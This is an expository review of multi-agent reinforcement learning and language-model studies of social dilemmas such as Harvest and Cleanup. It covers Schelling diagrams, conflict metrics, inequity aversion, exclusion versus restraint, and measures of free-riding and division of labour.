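To draw a diagram for Harvest or Cleanup, researchers need agents that reliably cooperate and agents that reliably defect. Hughes and colleagues produced them by changing the environment. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from gathering apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to clean. They conclude that the diagrams prove both games are social dilemmas, but strictly, the diagrams show this only for the games combined with these policies.

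In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues trained cooperators on the total reward of all agents and defectors on their own individual reward. They averaged the curves over 30 episodes. In Clean Up, apples started growing only when there were at least three cooperators. The game showed greed, because once enough agents were cleaning, another agent did better by staying out of the river. The open-map version of Harvest showed fear. It did not show greed, because an agent earned more by cooperating when everyone else did.

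This happens because a lone defector on that map does a great deal of damage. It eats the last apples in a patch, while the cooperators, which have learned to leave more apples standing, hold back even further. The defector's own share of the loss exceeds its gain. On a map with two separate rooms, severe harm required more than one defector, because an agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other.

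*OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, uses language models as agents and changes only their instructions. Guo and colleagues ran all five agents on GPT-6-Luna. In the prompts, they told each cooperator that the group's total mattered more than its own score, and that it was willing to give up some of its own reward for that total. They told each defector to care only about its own score, but didn't forbid it to clean. Every agent received an individual reward, whatever its role, and no agent knew the others' roles.

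The researchers ran every composition from zero to five cooperators on three seeds. Each seed was one episode with its own map and hidden rules, and the agents rotated roles from seed to seed. In the harvesting game, an agent earned more by defecting, however many of its companions cooperated. The game therefore had both greed, a gain from defecting when the others cooperate, and fear, a gain from defecting when the others defect, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The cleaning game had only greed, as in Chicken. A defector among four cooperators earned more than an agent in a fully cooperative group, but a lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a group of defectors, because apples grow only if somebody cleans.

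Three seeds are a small sample for this comparison, especially at the ends of the curves, which determine whether fear and greed hold. $C(0)$ comes from groups with a single cooperator and $D(4)$ from groups with a single defector, so each is based on one agent per episode in three episodes. The finding for the harvesting game is more reliable than either endpoint because defecting gave a higher reward at all five values of $x$. The absence of fear in the cleaning game depends on $C(0)$, though the game's rules also make it plausible.

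### The choice of labels

*SocialJax* and *OpenSocialJax* agree about greed in the cleaning game but not in the harvesting game. Their harvesting games have different rules, which may fully explain the disagreement, but their cooperators also differ. One set had learned restraint over a long training run, and the other were language models instructed to care about the group. If the prompted cooperators restrained themselves less effectively, a defector among them would have had less to lose by stripping the resource. The published diagrams aren't enough to separate these explanations.

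Every such diagram depends on which policies the researchers label as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues say that cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. They measure a behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam, and set one threshold for cooperators and another for defectors. Policies between the thresholds get neither label. For a common-pool game, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) labels policies as cooperative if they aim for the sustainable level of harvest and as defecting if they take more on average. A policy that takes slightly too much therefore gets the same label as one that empties the stock at once, though the two would produce very different curves.

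Perolat and colleagues show how much the choice of policy sets can matter. They divide the agents of their commons game in four ways, by speed, discount factor (0.99 or 0.9), neural network size, and ability to tag, and each division has its own diagram. A statement such as "Harvest is a Prisoner's Dilemma" is therefore shorthand for a claim about Harvest and two chosen sets of policies.

The equilibria have the same limitation, because the five-harvester diagram compares only plain restraint and plain stripping. It leaves out policies such as restraining until someone else is seen stripping, and then stripping too. If the other four harvesters followed that policy, a lone defector would earn between 10 and 26 apples, depending on how quickly they reacted. If they reacted fast enough, it would earn less than the 20 it gets by cooperating, so it would no longer gain by defecting.

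*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines cooperation as the joint strategy that gives the highest total reward, so researchers do not have to choose which behavior to label cooperative. A social dilemma arises if agents have an incentive to leave that strategy on their own. Applying the definition requires finding the best joint strategy and checking every alternative open to each agent, which is easy for five harvesters with two options each but infeasible for twelve agents in Harvest.

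A diagram also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma type in both Gathering and Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering, where the difficult skill is hitting a moving rival with the beam, and less in Wolfpack, where it is coordinating the hunt. Games with the same type of payoffs can therefore lead learning agents to different outcomes.

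### Gains now, losses later

In Harvest and Cleanup, the private gain also comes sooner than the shared loss. In the 2017 version of Harvest, an agent gets its reward when it eats an apple. If eating it leaves an empty position with four apples nearby instead of five, the average wait for a new apple there doubles from 10 steps to 20. The loss comes later and falls on whichever agent would have eaten the missing apple.

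Hughes and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice in the short term. Formally, over any sufficiently short stretch of steps, a defecting policy has the highest return, whatever the others do. In Cleanup, agents have to work before they get apples, and the lag can be long. In the cleaning game in *OpenSocialJax*, even after the first trial, when they had learned some of the tools, teams of GPT-6-Luna agents cleared their first waste around step 14 and ate their first apple around step 94.

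One way delay makes the dilemma worse is through discounting. Suppose a harvester gains 10 extra apples at once and the group loses 20 apples 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 20 apples count as only 7.3, less than the 10 gained. Even an agent that valued everyone's apples as much as its own would then strip the trees, although the undiscounted total would fall by 10. At this discount factor, the discounted loss drops below the gain once the delay reaches about 69 steps.

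Agents learning by trial and error also have to discover the connection between an act and its later harm. Hughes and colleagues call this the problem of temporal credit assignment, and describe such learning as noisy and prone to error. An agent that finds a bare patch at step 600 would have to connect it to apples that it and others outside its view ate hundreds of steps earlier, whereas the reward for eating those apples came immediately.

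However, Leibo and colleagues found that more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily in Gathering, probably because the benefit of tagging a rival comes only later.

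## How does conflict between agents show in total and individual reward?

Agents in harvesting games fight by hitting each other with beams. How much a fight lowers total reward depends on what the beam does, and in some games fighting raises total reward.

### What a hit costs

A successful fine in the games of Hughes and colleagues immediately lowers total reward by 51. A time-out in the 2017 version of Harvest lowers it only indirectly, if at all, through the up to 25 steps of harvesting the target misses and the time the attacker spends on the attack.

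Suppose ten hits land in an episode in which each agent eats 0.3 apples per step. With fines, total reward falls by 510. With time-outs, the targets lose 250 steps between them, in which they would have eaten about 75 apples. The total falls by 75 only if nobody else eats those apples. If rivals eat them, reward moves from the targets to the rivals and the total stays the same. If some of the apples stay on the trees and speed up regrowth, the total may be higher than it would have been without the hits.

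Individual returns differ in the same way. Fines can push an agent's return far below zero, which is easy to notice. An agent that spent 200 steps in time-out has fewer apples, but so does an agent that searched badly. In the version of Harvest in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a hit only moves the target to another starting point, so a fight may barely change the returns. Researchers therefore have to count hits or shots to measure how much agents fight.

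### The peace metric

Perolat and colleagues measure conflict by the average number of agents in play, which they call peace:

$$P = N - \frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1 + \dots + K_N]}{T}$$

Here $K_i$ is the number of steps that agent $i$ spends in time-out during an episode of $T$ steps. In a group of twelve, $P$ is 12 if nobody tags anyone. If agents serve 96 full time-outs of 25 steps each in an episode of 1,000 steps, they lose 96 × 25 = 2,400 of their 12,000 steps, and $P$ is 9.6. The lower bound of $P$ is 0, but no group can stay there because an agent has to be in play to tag another.

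*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) also divides the result by $N$, which gives the share of time that agents spend in play. This share ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.8 in the example.

Only shots that hit lower peace, so an agent that fires constantly but always misses leaves $P$ at its maximum. Peace also can't measure conflict when agents use a fining beam, because a fined agent stays in the game and $P$ equals $N$ however many fines agents impose. Hughes and colleagues don't report peace for this kind of beam. They use the letter $P$ for a different quantity, the number of waste cells that agents clean in Cleanup.

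### Gathering: scarce apples and frequent fire

Leibo and colleagues measured each agent's beam-use rate in the two-player game Gathering. This rate is the number of times an agent fires, divided by the time both players are in play. They trained two agents together for 40 million steps, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Between training runs, they varied how long an eaten apple took to return and how long a tagged player stayed out.

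Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. A long time-out makes tagging more rewarding because it gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate changed later, it nearly always went up.

The researchers also varied the agents, and those with a higher discount factor or a larger network fired more. But when apples returned faster than one agent could pick them, even agents with a higher discount factor didn't learn to attack, since a rival didn't reduce their harvest. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience (a million steps instead of 100,000) fired less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra practice improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

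Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent with an aggressive partner never gets that time and earns less. But two peaceful agents each earn more than two aggressive ones, and under the 2017 definition of a dilemma they must also have a higher total than a mixed pair. So fighting always lowered the total in these settings. This makes sense because leaving an apple on the ground only delays its replacement.

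### Harvest: the total recovers while peace falls

In Harvest, uneaten apples help new ones grow, so a time-out can benefit the group. Perolat and colleagues found this with twelve agents on a large open map. The agents were independent Q-learners, meaning each learned from its own rewards and could not negotiate with the others.

As a control, the researchers first trained one agent alone on a map small enough that even a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The agent's return rose steadily until its policy was close to optimal. The learning method could therefore discover restraint when a single agent bore all the consequences of overharvesting.

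With twelve agents, more training did not always mean more reward. Perolat and colleagues divide what happened into three phases.

The first phase, called naivety, lasts until about episode 900. The agents start by wandering at random and eating any apples they come across, then learn to head for areas dense with apples. They soon stop tagging because it brings them no benefit, so peace rises. Apples remain plentiful throughout each episode, and total reward is near its peak. But sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards, is already falling.

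Tragedy lasts from about episode 900 to about episode 1,500. All the agents now harvest quickly, and the trees have no time to recover. At the worst point, the map is bare about 500 steps into an episode, and no more apples can grow. The agents collect less than half as many apples as they did when they were acting randomly, so the average individual reward is lower even though each agent has become more skilled at harvesting.

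The next phase is maturity. Scarcity has made tagging worthwhile, because an agent that tags a rival beside one of the last apples can eat that apple. At first agents tag each other only when very few apples are left, but they gradually learn to do it when apples are more plentiful too. Peace falls steadily, while total reward and sustainability recover to slightly above their levels before the tragedy.

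Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of agents harvesting at any one time. If each of the twelve agents spends 25 of every 75 steps in time-out, only eight are in play on average. The pressure on the trees then falls by a third, even if the agents in play harvest as greedily as before.

To check that the beam was responsible, they repeated the experiment with tagging disabled. Agents often used up the apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability finished considerably lower than with the beam. This is good evidence that the beam protected the stock, but it doesn't show exactly how. Time-outs take agents off the map, but the risk of a hit might also teach agents to keep their distance, which would spread the harvest more evenly. Removing agents at random, at the same rate as the beam did, would separate the two effects.

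### Territory and exclusion

Another experiment gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to hold a territory, staying in a smaller part of the map than the others, driving them out with the beam, and generally keeping a healthy stock of apples inside. The eleven agents without a beam stripped most of the map of apples. Across runs with different random seeds, the agent with the beam collected more apples per episode than the others.

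The territory holder is in nearly the same position as the single agent in the control experiment. If it leaves an apple on the tree, it is likely to benefit from the regrowth, because other agents can't get in. Perolat and colleagues compare the territory to private property and note that territories have also developed in real fisheries. In the laboratory experiments of Janssen and Ostrom, people often cooperated by dividing the resource into territories. The artificial agents had no way to agree on boundaries, so they held only the territories they could defend.

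This experiment shows why a high individual return is poor evidence that the group is doing well. The tagger's policy seems to harvest sustainably if we consider only the tagger's apples, but the other agents had to find theirs on an overharvested map that the tagger had made smaller.

The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam again and tested whether walls would make it easier for agents to exclude others. Three of their maps had the same number and arrangement of apples. The first had walls around each region with a single entrance, the second had two more entrances per region, and the third had no interior walls. The fourth map had single entrances and one region where apples grew closer together, and so came back faster.

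Returns were more unequal on the maps with single entrances, where the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the reward for a long time. To see whether this advantage lasted, Perolat and colleagues picked out the agent that earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes and followed it through the rest of training. Its lead eventually disappeared on the map with equal regions and single entrances, but the others never caught up on the map with one richer region. Being first to learn brought no advantage on the maps with several entrances or no walls.

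A Schelling diagram of taggers and non-taggers, drawn after 3,000 episodes on the open map, shows how the beam affects individual incentives. An agent earns more by tagging whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for all twelve agents to tag. But the average return is highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so the total would rise if some agents stopped tagging in a group where everyone tags, or if some started in a group where nobody does.

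This differs from the usual dilemma, in which total reward is highest when everyone cooperates. If we call the non-taggers cooperators, the group with the highest total has seven cooperators and five defectors, and the cooperators earn less than the defectors. A researcher who chose the group's policies by total reward alone would choose this group.

A rising total can therefore come from exclusion. The falling peace metric suggests that exclusion explains the rise from episode 1,500 onwards, and the run without the beam supports this. Someone who looked only at the total over that period would see a group recovering from a tragedy of the commons, and might conclude that its members had learned to hold back.

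### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to get cooperation from agents that still learn individually. They started from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike unequal outcomes. If $N$ players receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, player $i$ has the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i \cdot \text{behind}_i - \beta_i \cdot \text{ahead}_i$$

The term $\text{behind}_i$ is the sum of the gaps between player $i$ and everyone who has more, divided by the number of other players, $N - 1$. The term $\text{ahead}_i$ is the corresponding sum for everyone who has less, also divided by $N - 1$.

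The weight $\alpha_i$ sets the player's penalty for being behind others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and $\beta_i$ sets its penalty for being ahead (advantageous inequity aversion). Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt, although in an agent they are only terms in a formula. Their strongest results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

An envious agent can gain utility by giving up some of its own reward to fine another player. In one example, one of five players has 20 apples and the other four have 10 each. For one of those four, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$, the penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5, which gives it a utility of −2.5. If it fines the leader, the leader drops to −30 and the player drops to 9. It is now behind only the three players with 10, by one apple each, so its penalty is 5/4 × 3 = 3.75 and its utility is 5.25. The fine raises its utility by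 7.75 and reduces the group's total from 60 to 9.

The formula assumes that everyone gets paid once. In Harvest, rewards arrive at different times, so an agent that has just eaten an apple would seem to be ahead of a neighbour that is about to eat one. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time:

$$e_{j,t} = \gamma\lambda\, e_{j,t-1} + r_{j,t}$$

The product of the discount factor $\gamma$ and a second constant $\lambda$ sets how fast old rewards fade from each player's running total. At every step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus penalties calculated from these totals, and it can observe every player's total.

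Because the penalties recur at every step, even a small weight matters. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.95, for instance, a single apple would raise its eater's running total by 1 at first, then by 0.95, then by 0.95², and so on, which adds up to 20 over all steps. For an agent that is ahead of everyone else, a $\beta$ of 0.05 would then produce penalties of about 0.05 × 20 = 1, enough to cancel the reward from the apple.

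### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

The experiments used groups of five agents and compared inequity-averse agents with ordinary selfish ones.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups where all five agents had it, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalties by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others to eat. Envy did not help. An envious agent can fine free-riders, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

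Guilt brought only a small improvement in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues think it gives agents a noisy signal, because who is ahead depends on the quickly changing arrangement of apples. Envy helped much more, and one envious agent among the five was enough. That agent fined others that overharvested, and the group then ate more apples and kept eating them until later in the episode.

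In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. Envy and guilt ease temporal credit assignment because they bring the bad consequence forward to about the time the agent does the damage.

Unlike in 2017, the extra apples in Harvest can't come from having fewer harvesters, because a fined agent stays in play. The fines must have changed how the agents harvest. They may still cause a mild form of exclusion. Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents may cooperate in Harvest partly by avoiding the one that imposes fines, and staying away from that agent also means not harvesting the apples near it.

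Selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, who keep cleaning or holding back while the others collect. Guilt therefore needs to be common in the group, whereas a single envious agent can discipline four others.

### What punishment costs the group

Since an apple adds 1 to the total and a successful fine subtracts 51, the number of fines in the 2018 games follows from the number of apples eaten, $A$, and the undivided collective return, $U$:

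$$U = A - 51F \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = \frac{A - U}{51}$$

If five agents eat 1,000 apples but have a collective return of only 490, they have imposed ten fines. In an episode of 1,000 steps, each agent therefore lands an average of one hit every 500 steps, and these hits cut the group's total reward by about half.

Hughes and colleagues plot apples and collective return separately for Harvest, and they conclude from the gap between the two that the envious groups lost huge amounts of reward to fines. They call this way of reaching cooperation grossly inefficient and note that people in laboratory games also punish at great cost. Even after fines were deducted, the envious groups had a much higher collective return than the selfish ones. The guilty agents in Cleanup avoided such losses.

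Fines also lower the scores of untrained agents. In the 2017 Harvest, agents acting at random earned almost as much as any group ever would. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) studied a two-player Cleanup with fines in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. Every training method began with a negative total because agents acting at random kept firing the punishment beam, and under every method they soon learned to stop. In a game with fines, a steep early rise in total reward may therefore mean only that the agents have stopped firing at random.

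Wei and colleagues also tested inequity aversion in Harvest with two agents, where it did not help. The inequity-averse pair earned a combined 0.43 per step and the selfish pair 0.49, or 430 and 490 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Both pairs had almost emptied the map by the end. The comparison used a single random seed, so the difference of 60 may be chance. A plausible reason for the lack of improvement is that the selfish agents already had nearly equal returns, with an equality score of 0.99 out of 1, and penalties for inequality have little effect on two agents that overharvest at the same rate.

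The best pair in that experiment earned 0.72 per step. Wei and colleagues had trained these agents to value equality and each other's future rewards, and the pair collected apples at an almost constant rate for the whole episode. The researchers also report that agents trained this way tended not to punish. With two agents in play throughout, the higher total most likely came from restraint.

### Exclusion or restraint in recent studies

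Researchers still describe the end of the 2017 experiment differently. Caftory and colleagues write that agents in the maturity phase adopt more sustainable strategies that balance immediate reward against preserving the commons. *Gossip Agents* says that sustainability in Harvest came from excluding competitors rather than from voluntary restraint. The falling peace metric and the run without the beam favour the second description, at least for the open map.

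The recovery doesn't always happen. Caftory and colleagues reproduced the 2017 pattern with Q-learners, but agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), now a more common method, reached the tragedy and stayed there, even with different settings and longer training. PPO learns from recent play, whereas Q-learners also reuse stored older experience. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once every agent harvests greedily, recent play no longer contains examples of anything better.

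Q-learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. In *Gossip Agents*, the average return of ten ordinary Q-learners reached about 67 apples each, then fell to about 50. The average time at which they collected rewards fell from about step 480 to about step 260. These agents had a time-out beam and were less peaceful than the other groups in the study, yet the decline continued, so fighting is not enough to protect the stock. The two studies differ in map, group size and how far agents can see, any of which might explain why the beam helped in only one of them.

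The other groups in *Gossip Agents* had reputations. An agent's reputation improved if others saw it leave one of the last two apples in view uneaten. It got worse if they saw the agent eat such an apple, if there were no apples in sight, or if the agent fired at another in good standing. At each step, an agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, was added to the reward it learned from, but not to its reported return. These groups averaged more than 110 apples per agent, more than twice the final level of the group without reputations. They were also more peaceful, so their higher total can't have come from more time-outs.

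This is strong evidence that restraint can produce a higher total than fighting. It doesn't show that agents will discover restraint on their own, because a perfect reputation earned an agent as much reward per step as eating an apple. Some exclusion also remained. When all ten agents shared their opinions of each other, the average return was highest, but returns were less equal and peace was slightly lower than when opinions spread only locally or not at all. A larger share of the shots also hit agents with bad reputations. The study suggests that agents known to everyone as offenders may have been timed out repeatedly and struggled to restore their reputations.

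*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* uses a version of Harvest in which conservation recovered during training, as it did in 2017, but fighting mostly died down instead of spreading. At first, the apples ran out sooner as agents learned to harvest efficiently, but they later lasted longer, until the stock survived the whole episode. Beam use fell towards zero for all but two of the algorithms. A hit in this version only moves the target elsewhere on the map, so agents could not have saved the apples by keeping rivals out of play, and most likely harvested more carefully instead.

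Caftory and colleagues trained a model to predict which episodes would score better on a chosen measure and used its predictions as the agents' reward. Combining total reward with peace in that measure made the agents more peaceful than using total reward alone, without lowering total reward. So a group can do well in Harvest without widespread tagging, even when a time-out beam is available.

A high total reward can still be very unevenly distributed. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) compares agents that could see each other's rewards with agents that had to estimate them from behaviour. In Harvest, the agents that saw the true rewards had the highest collective return, but almost all of the additional reward went to one agent. Returns alone can't show whether that agent kept the others away or was just better at finding apples. To tell, a researcher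 would need to know who fired at whom and where each agent spent its time. Perolat and colleagues, for example, plotted the tagger's apples against the size of its range.

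## How can free-riding be told apart from a division of labour?

Two teams can have the same individual returns even though different agents did the work. Suppose five agents in Cleanup finish an episode with 100, 100, 300, 300 and 300 apples. In one team, the two agents with 100 cleaned the river while the other three harvested. In another, the three agents with 300 took turns cleaning the river, and the two with 100 never cleaned and were also bad at finding apples. Both teams have a collective return of 1,100. Ranking the agents by return doesn't reveal who cleaned either, because the agents that never cleaned are at the top in one team and at the bottom in the other.

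### When is a harvester a free-rider?

Knowing who cleaned is not enough to tell free-riding from a division of labour. The three harvesters in the first team fit the definition of free-riders, because they ate apples that grew thanks to others' cleaning and did no cleaning themselves. They may still be doing what is best for the group if two cleaners are enough to keep the river clean.

A better test is to ask how the total reward would change if one of the harvesters cleaned instead. If it would rise, the harvester is gaining at the group's expense. If it would fall, the team has a productive division of labour, though perhaps an unfair one.

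More cleaning isn't always better. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained groups of six agents in Cleanup and found that the best arrangement was two cleaners and four harvesters. Agents that learned only from the whole group's reward typically settled on four cleaners and two harvesters. When the agents' own rewards made up a fifth of the training signal, two of the cleaners moved to the orchard and the group earned 33 per cent more. Those two agents stopped contributing, and the group gained from it. (The roles come from one typical run out of eight, because agents took different roles in different runs.)

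Researchers therefore need a record of contributions to see who did the work, and the total to judge whether the group did enough.

### Recording contributions and restraint

In Cleanup, the obvious thing to record is how much waste each agent clears. Guo and colleagues report this count in *SocialJax* because returns alone don't fully describe what agents do. Agents that learned from their own rewards cleared about 9 river tiles, while those that learned from the total reward cleared about 110.

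A count of each agent's cleaning should include only the waste it removes. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) does not count firing the cleaning beam away from the river. This measures what the group gets from a cleaner, which can differ from how much the cleaner gives up. A clumsy cleaner may lose a lot of harvesting time and clear little waste.

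Restraint in Harvest is harder to record because it consists of apples that an agent could have eaten and didn't. *SocialJax* counts the apples left on the map. On the open map, agents left about one apple when they learned from their own rewards and about 24 when they learned from the total. Agents trained only on others' rewards left about 38, but they collected 255 apples, compared with 420 for agents trained on the total. Guo and colleagues explain that agents trained only on others' rewards may leave apples for one another that nobody then eats. A high count of remaining apples can therefore result from careful harvesting or from very little harvesting.

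The number of apples left also describes the whole group, so it can't show which agent stripped a patch. McKee and colleagues built a measure called abstention that scores each agent in a version of Harvest with separate patches. An agent that never eats the last apple in a patch scores 1. The score falls each time the agent eats a patch's last apple, and falls further if this happens early in the episode, when the patch could still have produced many more apples.

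McKee and colleagues tested both measures on agents with different social preferences. Each agent had a target for how reward should be split between itself and the others, written as an angle from 0° (all for itself) to 90° (all for the others). Agents with higher angles abstained more in Harvest and cleaned more in Cleanup, where each extra ten degrees was associated with cleaning about 17 more units of waste per episode. Both measures therefore tracked the agents' preferences, at least in the two mixed populations tested.

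The reverse inference is less safe. In populations of thirty agents that all had an angle of 90°, most agents worked for the group while a few specialised in collecting the reward. The other agents' preferences could be satisfied only if some agents ate the apples. A researcher who looked only at contributions might call those few agents selfish, but they had the same preferences as the rest.

### People at the river

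Cleanup was a popular test of learning agents for years before anyone compared the results with human play. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 120 participants through University College London, who played in groups of five for 14 episodes of about two minutes each. Participants received £15 plus half a penny for every point they scored, so collecting apples earned them money.

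In seven of the episodes, each player had their own colour, and bars on the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the other seven, all the other players looked alike and each participant saw only their own bar. Half of the groups started with the identifiable condition and half with the anonymous one.

The researchers counted the steps on which each player cleaned and the apples each player ate. They used apples instead of points because players could fine each other, which would have mixed punishment into the comparison. They then fitted two straight lines. Write $c_j$ for player $j$'s cleaning and $A_j$ for their apples, with a bar for the group's average:

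$$A_j - \bar{A} \approx -0.97\,(c_j - \bar{c})$$

$$\bar{A} \approx \text{constant} + 3.69\,\bar{c}$$

The first line compares players within a group. A player who cleaned for ten more steps than the group average ate about ten fewer apples than the average (the 95 per cent interval for the slope runs from −1.06 to −0.88). The second line compares groups. Groups whose members cleaned for ten more steps on average ate about 37 more apples per member (interval for the slope 3.42 to 3.97).

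Pooling all the players would hide this reversal. If members of one group average 40 steps of cleaning and members of another average 80, then by the second line, members of the harder-working group eat about 148 more apples each. Someone in that group who cleans for 100 steps eats about 19 fewer apples than the group's average, but still 128 more than the average member of the other group. In the pooled data, the people who clean most would seem to benefit from cleaning, although they eat fewer apples than members of their own group who clean less.

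How far the pooled slope misleads depends on how much groups differ. If $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in cleaning that lies between groups, the pooled slope is

$$\beta_{\text{pooled}} = 3.69\,\lambda - 0.97\,(1-\lambda)$$

This is zero when $\lambda$ is about 0.21, so at that value a researcher would find no overall relation between cleaning and eating, although both relations are strong. Hughes and colleagues compare the reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which combining subgroups removes or reverses a trend found in every one of them.

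The within-group slope can overstate how many apples a player loses by cleaning more, because the extra cleaning may also raise the group's average harvest. Suppose both lines describe cause and effect. If one of five players cleans for ten more steps, the group's average cleaning rises by 2 steps and its average harvest by 7.4 apples. The cleaner drops 7.8 apples relative to that average, so its own harvest falls by only 0.4, while each companion's rises by 9.3. The cleaner falls almost ten apples behind each companion, almost entirely because the companions gain.

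That near-zero cost is an average over very different situations. Hughes and colleagues also labelled a player a cooperator in any episode with at least 76 steps of cleaning, and compared average harvests:

| Other players who clean | Player cleans | Player doesn't clean |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 150 apples | 110 apples |
| All four | 372 apples | 466 apples |

A player gains from cleaning when nobody else cleans and loses from it when everybody else cleans. The same pattern, greed without fear, appears in the versions of the game played by learning agents and language models.

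The two slopes are correlations, and a group with skilful players might both clean more and eat more. The researchers also controlled whether players were identifiable, which gives firmer evidence. Groups cleaned for 396 steps in total and earned 1,227 points when players were identifiable, compared with 337 steps and 982 points when they were anonymous, so making contributions visible raised the collective return.

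### The effective number of cleaners

With a record of who cleared what, one number can describe how widely a team shares the work. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues use the effective number of cleaners:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste tiles the team clears. If two agents clear 50 tiles each and the other three clear none, the two each have a share of 0.5, the squared shares add up to 0.5, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. If one agent clears 80 tiles and the other four clear 5 each, the squared shares add up to 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 1.5. All five agents clean in the second team, but it scores lower because one of them clears 80% of the tiles. If all five had equal shares, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would be 5.

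The number depends only on shares, so a team that clears 10 tiles can score the same as one that clears 100. A team also scores 2 whether two specialists keep the river clean or two agents struggle while three others free-ride.

Another problem is that the measure counts only cleared tiles, so agents that do the earlier stages of cleaning in *OpenSocialJax* get no credit. Waste in this game has three shades. Agents must lighten dark waste twice before anyone can clear it, and each stage needs a different tool. In one team of GPT-6-Sol agents, an agent that cleaned nothing in the second trial saw three others divide the work by stage. One lightened 4 dark tiles, another lightened 11 medium ones, and the third cleared 12 light ones. Counting only the cleared tiles that the observing agent saw gives an effective number of 1, while counting all 27 jobs gives 2.6.

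### Eight language models at the river

Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played three episodes per game, and each episode had five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map with the same hidden rules. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see each other's scores, but each could carry its own notes from one trial to the next.

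In the cleaning game, the effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for every model except the small Qwen3.5-4B. It fell even for Claude Opus 5.5, which spread the work most widely. The number for Qwen3.5-4B rose, probably because its agents took longer to learn which tools worked.

A falling number could mean that the agents were settling into useful roles or that more of them were free-riding. Guo and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing total cleaning and returns in the second trial with those in the fifth. They left out the first trial because the agents were still learning how to use the tools.

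| Models | Total cleaning | Returns | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemma 4 31B | Stayed high | Held or rose | Specialisation |
| GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Fell noticeably | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Fell slightly | Fell | Unclear |

This indirectly tests what would happen if a harvester cleaned. The four models in the middle row had already cleaned more and earned more on the same maps, so their teams would probably have gained if the agents that stopped cleaning had kept cleaning. GLM-5.3-Flash is less clear because its cleaning declined about as little as Claude's, so something else may have lowered its returns.

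The agents' notes show how the burden of cleaning the river could shift. In one team of GPT-6-Luna agents, an agent recorded after the second trial that it had cleared 49 tiles, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and eaten nothing. A teammate in the same trial ate 39 apples without entering the river, and concluded that putting the orchard first had worked. Each agent saw only its own apples, so the second had reason to repeat its approach and little evidence of how much its harvest depended on the first agent's cleaning.

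However, notes are weaker evidence than a record of actions. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent planned to collect the right tools quickly and clear a stretch of waste in the third trial, but cleared none.

### Eight language models in the orchard

In the harvesting game, Guo and colleagues measured orchard lifetime, the step at which an agent eats the last apple on the map. Every team exhausted its orchard before the end of the trial. The GPT models and the open-source models did so early each time and didn't improve with experience.

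Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard going for much longer. After its first trial, one agent that had helped to strip a patch resolved never to take the last three apples. Orchard lifetime peaked in the second trial and then fell. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile because others would strip the patches anyway. One agent, whose rivals were four other copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do."

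Returns alone would overstate how much Claude's restraint achieved. Its agents averaged 13.5 points per trial, about a third more than the 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol's agents. But an apple's value in this game depends on its colour and ripeness, and Claude's agents got 0.84 points per apple against 0.73 for GPT-6-Sol's. That works out to roughly 16 apples per Claude agent and 14 per GPT-6-Sol agent. Only about half of the advantage therefore came from eating more apples, and the rest from picking them at a better time.

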